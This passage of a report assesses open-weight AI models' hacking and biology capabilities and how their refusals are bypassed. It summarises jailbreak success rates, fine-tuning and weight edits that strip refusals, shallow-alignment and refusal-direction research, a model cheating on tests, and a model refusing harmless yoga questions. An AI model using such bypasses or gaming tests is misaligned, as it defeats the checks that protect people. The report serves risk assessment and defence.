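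All these comparisons measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled. The proprietary models in the Kimi K3 tests also ran without safeguards, except for the refusal training in their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it and refused nothing.

### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI has a cybersecurity version of its capabilities index, built from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well models build exploits. Mantell and Stewart report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, the highest for any open-weight model in October 2026. Among proprietary models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 had scored 162 and Mythos Preview 165. By October the leading proprietary models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

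This is the source of Barry's estimate that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind on cyber. But that estimate counts back from October, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. The lag was about four months when measured at release, as AISI measures it, because GPT-5.5 was the first public model to score above 160. Epoch AI's and AISI's results are therefore closer than their headline figures. The same correction weakens the case that open-weight models lag further in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI's average lag was also four months. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which it rated level with a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old model in cyber.

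Z.ai's own results show that specialised training can make a model much more capable in cybersecurity than its predecessor. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known flaws, it scored 84.5%, just above Mythos 5. Z.ai and its partners also tested it on real software and reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects.

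Outside testers largely back up these scores, which deserve some suspicion because they are the developer's own. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable at exploit building as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, a competitor, also conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier.

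*Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in separate tests. Testers have to watch for forbidden shortcuts, because a model that uses one to reach the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have.

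### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Benchmarks use old flaws and artificial networks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) instead describes a test of whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users.

Firefox is open-source, so its maker, Mozilla, publishes the code for a security fix before the corrected browser reaches users. During this time, called the patch gap, anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack users who don't have the update yet. This used to take a lot of time and expertise, or access to a frontier model.

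Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to develop a working attack. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

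The published fixes alone were not enough to build a working attack. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 used a fix to gain control over part of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections blocked the attack. It then diagnosed the failures, dropped approaches that didn't work and added more stages until the attack succeeded. Against the most recent versions, it also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

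Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preliminary testing and for building a realistic offline copy of the conditions at each release. An attacker who targets today's Firefox doesn't have to recreate past conditions, but would probably still have to pay for some of the trial and error. The $1,000 is therefore best understood as the cost of one more attack for someone who already has a working set-up. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but specialists built their set-up, and it's less clear that a beginner could have done so.

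They spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks on Google Chrome, all of which failed. This is a useful check on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 did well on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, because a real attack on Chrome also has to get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues don't consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since attacks using better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

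Proprietary models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic had Mythos Preview build exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches, and it produced eight. It also produced eight full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Each attack gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models also produced some exploits with their safeguards turned off. GLM-5.3 changed who could get this help. The Epoch AI team described its work as a security exercise and never met a refusal from Z.ai or any other provider. An attack on Firefox didn't require the extra ability of the leading proprietary models, though an attack on Chrome may still require it.

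### Biology and chemistry

There is much less evidence on biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangerous skills from its cyber results, and the best biology tests provide few quantitative results for open-weight models.

The most widely used biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. They focus on troubleshooting, such as working out why an experiment failed, because people normally learn this at the bench and seldom write it down. The test concentrates on methods that could be misused but leaves out overtly hazardous material. In 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

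A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the provider's biological content filter turned off. The model scored 52.0%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. It also scored 64.7% on a test about especially worrying human pathogens and 53.2% on 96 questions about knowledge that only a few specialists have.

Refusals make such scores hard to compare. Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test when counting only the questions it answered, but it refused over 90% of the questions, and those it answered may have been easier than the rest. A model can also refuse and still give an answer. GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the attempts at one computer-based biology task, but in those attempts it usually went on to submit a partly correct answer.

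eWeek lists DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, among those whose models were tested on the original VCT. SecureBio also compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models, but its written results give no scores for them. There appears to be no stated VCT score for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so nobody can calculate how far open-weight models lag in dangerous biology, as AISI did for hacking.

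CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were right, so the test measured only willingness to answer.

There seems to be even less evidence for chemistry, as none of these evaluators gives an open-weight model's score on a test of dangerous chemistry. The closest results are from FrontierScience, a test of ordinary science made up of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 74.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 73.5%, against 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is far larger in exploit building, where they scored 21.4% and 57.2%.

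How worrying this is depends on what makes biological and chemical weapons hard to produce. If the main obstacle is textbook knowledge and reasoning, open-weight models may be closer to the frontier in this area than in hacking. If it is practical skill of the kind the VCT is meant to test, the science scores are little help in judging how close those models are.

The length of the lag may also matter less in biology than in cybersecurity. Attackers' hacking tools have to keep improving because defenders keep fixing flaws, but biology has no equivalent of weekly security updates. o3 had outscored most virologists by the spring of 2025, so even an open-weight model 18 months behind in late 2026 would be at about that level, unless its developer had filtered the relevant material out of the training data. This is a guess based on dates, and a direct test could easily prove it wrong.

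A high VCT score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk. A model that can answer a question about a failed experiment may not be able to help a novice carry out an experiment, and researchers can only test that with human participants.

### Does the ranking change with the domain?

The table sets out what is known about six open-weight models. "No score" means that none of the evaluations above gives one.

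| Open-weight model | General ability | ExploitBench | Simulated network attacks | Dangerous biology or chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days behind at release | No score | Level with Mythos 5 on three new ranges | No score |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index | 54.4% (Z.ai's figure) | 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios | No score |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days behind at release | 32% | Step 17 of 32 on "The Last Ones" | No score |
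| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 or 6 months behind, depending on the tests | 21–24% | Step 11 of 32 on "The Last Ones" | Willingness tested, accuracy not |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 or 8 months behind, depending on the tests | No score | Below Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones" | No score |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days behind at release | No score | No score | No score |

In cybersecurity, the order of the weaker models is fairly clear, with Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, which is ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The order at the top is less clear because no independent test has covered both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. UK AISI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach its level on the new cyber ranges, which suggests that it is ahead of GLM-5.3.

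No two models in the table clearly trade places when ranked by hacking instead of general ability, but the gaps between them change a great deal. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, are almost level in science and mathematics but far apart on a long attack. A new leader in general ability can also be little better at hacking than earlier models. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model of November 2025, it found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

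Even that rough agreement might not extend to biology. A developer can train a model on security exercises without teaching it any virology, and can filter out one subject and keep the other. So GLM-5.3's strength at building exploits is no reason to expect it to score higher or lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the VCT.

Some gaps in the table exist because evaluators have had little time to test recent releases such as Amazon Ergo. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 in the days before its planned open-weight release, but UK AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after the model became available to download.

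## Experiments on safeguards in open-weight models

Open-weight models differ widely in skill, but their safeguards might be similarly weak. Several groups have tested this by attacking models' refusals and then measuring what the models can do without them.

### Jailbreaking DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request. FAR.AI then tried three jailbreaks, none of which required advanced technical skill.

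| Type of jailbreak | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused from social media | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim about who the user is | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The message and the system's standing instructions |
| Text placed in the model's own reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of those and part of the reply |

The testers used only DeepSeek's official API, so any paying customer could have done the same. Someone running a downloaded copy controls everything in the last column by default. The jailbreak from social media was originally for an older model, DeepSeek V3.2, and worked unchanged on the new one.

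Struppek and colleagues don't say who or what judged the answers, or how many requests they used (at least 223, if 99.6% is a plain share of requests). Success rates depend heavily on the judge, so not naming it would normally be a serious weakness. But they also checked the jailbroken model's ability in biology, chemistry and coding, and found that it kept nearly all of it, so it's unlikely that the judge was mostly counting empty answers as successes. They give no scores for this check.

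FAR.AI's November test of Kimi K3.1 Pro had a similar result. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they added the same short piece of text to each request, the highest compliance rate they recorded was 99.4%, and the attack worked in every domain they tested.

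For hacking, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. CAISI found that the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 allowed it to help develop exploits, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing on UK AISI's simulated networks. The compliance rate in FAR.AI's tests, 0.3%, was probably so much lower because the requests were openly harmful, while a task on a simulated network looks like ordinary security work. If so, the low rate shows that the model recognises blatant requests, but it is weak evidence of how much hacking help the model withholds.

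It was cheap to eliminate almost all of both models' refusals. By contrast, the cost of reliably jailbreaking the four proprietary models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* varied more than a hundredfold.

### Removing refusals from the weights

A jailbreak doesn't change the model, so the attacker has to use it every time. Someone with the weights can instead remove the refusals permanently. OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing the original in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

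Removing a model's refusals doesn't require OpenAI's training tools, which are far better than those of most misusers. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals by fine-tuning models on only 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They also removed them by editing the weights directly, without training. This method needs less computing power and did less damage to the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions.

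Users sometimes describe models altered by direct editing as "abliterated". *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the journal *CTC Sentinel* on terrorist misuse, reports that such models have almost no guardrails left.

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A company might adapt an open-weight model for customer service, not notice that this weakened its safeguards, and then publish the new version or offer it through an API.

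Proprietary models can share this weakness if their providers let customers fine-tune them. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model and three proprietary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were all vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks. Refusals are easy to undo in both kinds of model because refusal training leaves most of what a model has learned in place. However, the provider of a proprietary model can screen customers' training data or stop offering fine-tuning.

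### The safety gap and model size

If refusals come off this easily, then what matters is how much ability they were hiding. Dombrowski and colleagues call this the safety gap, and they measure it with two numbers. The first is *c*, the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with. The second is *a*, its accuracy on questions that test related knowledge. Their estimate of the model's effective dangerous capability is

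*E* = *a* × *c*,

and the safety gap is *E* after someone removes the safeguards minus *E* before.

To measure compliance, the testers generated 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They used a language model called StrongREJECT to judge whether each answer complied. They measured accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The testers also took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even if the model would have refused.

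The tests covered the Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The safety gap, which is the increase in a model's usable dangerous capability when fine-tuning removes its safeguards, was wider for larger models. This is to be expected. Suppose a small model answers 30% of the knowledge questions correctly and a large one 80%, and that both comply with 10% of dangerous requests before fine-tuning and 95% after it. If the models are as accurate on dangerous requests as on the knowledge questions, fine-tuning raises the share of dangerous requests answered correctly from 3% to 28.5% for the small model and from 8% to 76% for the large one.

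| | Accuracy | *E* before | *E* after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30% | 0.03 | 0.285 | 0.255 |
| Large model | 80% | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The refusals failed equally badly in both models, but the gap is more than twice as wide for the large model because it had more knowledge to begin with.

The real difference between two such models is probably greater than the difference between these numbers. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. In the example, the small model's accuracy is five percentage points above chance and the large model's is 55 points above. The large model's margin over chance is 11 times the small model's, yet its *E* after fine-tuning is less than three times as high. The formula therefore overstates the danger of small models with little knowledge.

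Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of this measure. The two numbers come from different sets of questions, so multiplying them only approximates how often the model gives a correct and useful answer to a dangerous request. Measuring that directly would require a collection of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers. The researchers know of no such collection, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

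A narrow safety gap does not necessarily mean that a model is safe. A model that never refuses anything has a gap of zero, because it has no safeguards to remove. *E* after safeguards are removed is more useful for comparing the danger of two open-weight models. Model size predicts this value better within a family, where one developer trained all the models in much the same way, than between families.

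### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals reveals what it can already do, but a determined attacker might also teach it more. Wallace and colleagues tried to find the upper limit of what such an attacker could get from gpt-oss-120b. They imagined one with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not have built a model of this quality from scratch. They then trained the model as this attacker would, using OpenAI's best training methods, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

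The biology training taught the model to answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory protocols while using a web browser. It also included the examples that taught the model to stop refusing. The cybersecurity training used puzzles from hacking competitions.

They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's proprietary model o3 that didn't refuse. This version stood in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a proprietary model, or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking questions.

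Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On one of the biology tests, which asks for long written answers, the model that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. But the fine-tuned model was worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had created training data for that skill. Letting several copies of the model answer and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

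The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was weaker than o3 in cybersecurity.

On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before malicious fine-tuning. gpt-oss was clearly ahead on one, a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models. If anything, they overestimated the addition, because they didn't give the other models the same malicious fine-tuning.

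OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning. That finding contributed to the decision to release the model.

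The study is a good template for testing other releases, but its reassuring result reflects the models available in August 2025. OpenAI was already treating one proprietary model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Open-weight models were only months behind in general ability, so one with similar knowledge was probably not far off. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues wrote that even the best models struggled to complete complex operations from start to finish, but Kimi K3.1 Pro can now complete some attacks on simulated networks that have real-time antivirus software.

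Anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can now fine-tune it with better methods and data than existed in 2025, so the upper limit that OpenAI found may have risen. But stronger open-weight models are now available, so an attacker has less reason to spend a million dollars improving an old one. The extra risk from gpt-oss is therefore probably still small, but this isn't evidence that a newer open-weight model would pass the same test.

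### Filtering the training data

Refusals hide knowledge that a model still has, whereas data filtering is meant to prevent the model from learning it. If the bakery's chatbot has memorised the rye loaf recipe but refuses to share it, a customer can look for wording that gets round the refusal. If the recipe was never in its training data, no wording will extract it, and removing the refusals will only make the chatbot guess.

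O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after removing material relevant to biological threats from the training data. Their filter searched the documents for suspicious terms, then passed those that contained any to a classifier, which decided what to remove. This reduced the computation needed, since most documents never reached the classifier. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated ones.

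The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best such safeguard the team tested.

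Removing refusals took far less text. Even if each of the 51 examples that Dombrowski and colleagues used were 1,000 tokens long, 300 million tokens would be nearly 6,000 times as much. Fine-tuning to replace missing knowledge has to teach the model a subject, rather than only change how it responds, which is all that removing refusals requires.

Still, 300 million tokens is not much for a well-funded attacker. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10^19 in total for a model of this size. One modern data-centre processor could do that in less than a day. Finding that much relevant text may be harder than paying for the computing. Someone with the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could run a much larger attack than *Deep Ignorance* did, and a model that resisted the smaller attack might not resist the larger one.

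The filtered models could also use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The bakery's chatbot has the same weakness. A customer who pastes in the rye loaf recipe can ask how to scale it up, and the chatbot can answer from its general knowledge of baking. So filtering gives the most protection when the missing material is hard to find elsewhere, and little when a web search turns it up. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other safeguards.

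OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only part of the relevant training data achieves little. The company removed some hazardous material with an existing filter and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data did not have that cut, and then compared the two. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had no substantial effect. This is probably because the same facts appear in many documents, so the remaining half still covered most of them.

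Another, more comforting reading is that an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more biology data may not gain much quickly, since halving that data made so little difference.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot has since tried filtering on a model about 400 times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, this time for cybersecurity. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws rise steadily during this training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general data and security tasks among the model's training exercises. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

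Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To succeed, it has to make the program run code of its choosing, and it has three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

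| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the further training would otherwise have added to Kimi K3's score. This is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's explanation of where the skill came from. If it had come entirely from the security material and tasks, removing them should have brought the score back to near 33%. Either Moonshot missed a good deal of security material, or most of the skill came from learning to program and to persist with long tasks. Maier seems to lean towards the second explanation, noting that the ability emerged without anyone deliberately training the model to hack.

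Hacking would be much harder to filter out of training data than virology. A developer can leave out most of what is written about dangerous viruses and still have a good programming assistant. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing one, so a developer that removed everything useful for hacking would have little programming data left.

An attacker could also make up for some of the loss by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks within three attempts would have about a 43% chance on each attempt. With five attempts it would solve about 94%, more than the unfiltered model does with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and extra attempts won't help if the unsolved 19% depend on knowledge the model lacks. Still, the calculation shows that a loss of 9.5 points is a small obstacle for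 a patient attacker who has downloaded the model.

Fine-tuning might restore the missing skill too. Moonshot's comparison covers the model only as the company trained it, so it doesn't show how well the filtering would withstand an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking by training it on security exercises, which shows that a capable developer could do the necessary training, though it would be expensive on a model of Kimi's size.

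Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says the released model is still behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. The filtering also put it behind the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on this test, when it would otherwise have been ahead. Judged by marginal risk, this makes the filtering worth more than a 9.5-point difference would otherwise be, because an attacker who wanted exploits could already download DeepSeek's model.

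This argument covers only exploit building, the one skill Moonshot tested. A long attack on a network takes other skills too, and UK AISI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on its new ranges, even after the cuts. For such attacks, the release does seem to have extended what people can do with downloaded weights.

### Weak refusals and unequal capabilities

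For refusals alone, treating open-weight models as one class is close to correct. The best attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded on more than 99% of requests, and OpenAI reduced its own model's refusals to nearly zero. Nobody has tested every open-weight model this way, but in these experiments no model's refusals withstood a serious attempt to remove them.

The abilities that refusals block vary much more. On Moonshot's test, two versions of Kimi released months apart scored 33.3% and 81.0%. OpenAI's gpt-oss could outperform experts on some biology tasks but not others, however the company modified it. In the safety-gap experiments, removing refusals with the same methods exposed much more dangerous knowledge in large models than in small ones.

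It is therefore little help in judging an open-weight model's danger to know that its developer reports that it refuses nearly all harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases for relying on such refusal figures, which cover only the version the developer published. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss in August 2025.

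## Why refusal training can be bypassed: theory and studies of model internals

Refusals are easy to remove from open-weight models because of how developers train models to refuse. Developers of proprietary models use much the same training, so their models probably have similar weaknesses, although classifiers and account bans add further protection. Most of the evidence on how refusal training fails comes from small open-weight models, though, because outsiders can't examine the internals of proprietary ones.

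### From example refusals to written policies

A language model writes by predicting one token after another. Before refusal training, it is pretrained on an enormous collection of text, in the first and longest stage of its training. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, harmful or not.

The simplest way to train a model to refuse is to fine-tune the base model on example conversations in which the assistant politely refuses a harmful request. In preference training, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them according to people's judgements of which answers are better, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In some versions, the judgements come from an AI model applying written principles. With these methods, the model never sees the rules and has to infer them from many examples, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies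 as a drawback.

OpenAI's alternative is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests together with the relevant part of its written safety policy, and collects the model's reasoning and answers. It deletes the policy from the requests and fine-tunes the model on the resulting examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy unprompted. Finally, a scoring model that is given the policy rewards good answers. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version of this method, with a written policy for each of eight categories of harm.

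### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first is *competing objectives*. A model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other aims. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training, so a model can understand some inputs that it never learned to refuse.

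*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested these ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading proprietary models of spring 2023, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red-teaming. When told to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase that rarely comes before a refusal, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was only a greeting. Rules that banned the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, while the opposite rules worked on none. These results are what competing objectives would predict, although with 32 requests the difference between 22% and 6% is only seven successes against two.

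One test of mismatched generalisation put the requests into a standard computer encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read it and complied with 3% of them. GPT-4 could read it and complied with 34%, so its greater ability had created a new weakness. Combinations of techniques worked best, and for every request, at least one attack succeeded on each model. Claude refused all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but this didn't protect it from the other attacks.

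Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly because they had no access to the models' weights. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described these explanations as a prominent hypothesis and said the causes were not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, based on attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

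Reasoning may narrow the mismatch. In 2023, Wei and colleagues expected that later models would learn to follow a letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 couldn't reliably handle, which would give attackers another opening. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 could read that cipher. In an example OpenAI published, o1 decoded a request, compared it with the policy and refused. Its reasoning turned an unfamiliar input into a familiar one before it answered. One example chosen by the developer doesn't establish how often this works. Reasoning also doesn't address competing objectives, because a reasoning model still has to follow instructions.

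### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Let *x* be a harmful request, *h* a harmful answer and *h*₁ the first token of that answer. The probability that the model gives the answer is

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero just by making its first word unlikely. The rest of the answer may still be almost certain to follow once that word is written, in which case anything that gets the model past the first word also gets the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary refusal training works roughly this way.

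The central experiment used base models with no refusal training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its reply with a stock refusal phrase. For Gemma 7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The phrase made the base models look almost as safe as models with refusal training. The researchers then compared models with and without this training token by token on harmful answers, and found that they differed mostly over the first few tokens. When the researchers started the trained Llama model's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

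The training data help explain this. The refusals people write as examples start refusing immediately, rather than partway through a harmful answer. In preference training, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the scoring would penalise. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) give mathematical analyses in which the training signal is strong for early tokens and weak for later ones.

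This account helps explain why placing text in DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply worked so well as a jailbreak, and why so little fine-tuning is enough to remove refusals. In Qi and colleagues' tests, six small weight updates on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on the trained Llama model from 1.5% to 87.9%.

They also tried to fix this by fine-tuning the model on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The 42.1% success rate fell to 2.8%. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%, and deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data still worked as an attack. So shallow training seems to be a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

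More recent methods extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes how training is staged and reports that this suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which describes current models' safety alignment as still shallow, trains a model to assess the request in writing before replying, and this assessment then accounts for most of the safety effect.

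The word "shallow" describes training's effect on a model's output, not the model's ability to recognise harm. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs that a model has recognised harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. The model has the information it needs to stop, but ordinary training doesn't make it act on that information.

### A direction for refusal

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, so a consistent difference between two sets of activations is a direction in that space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

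In each model, the researchers found one direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. When they erased it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because it said yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results suggest that the direction causes refusals rather than merely accompanying them.

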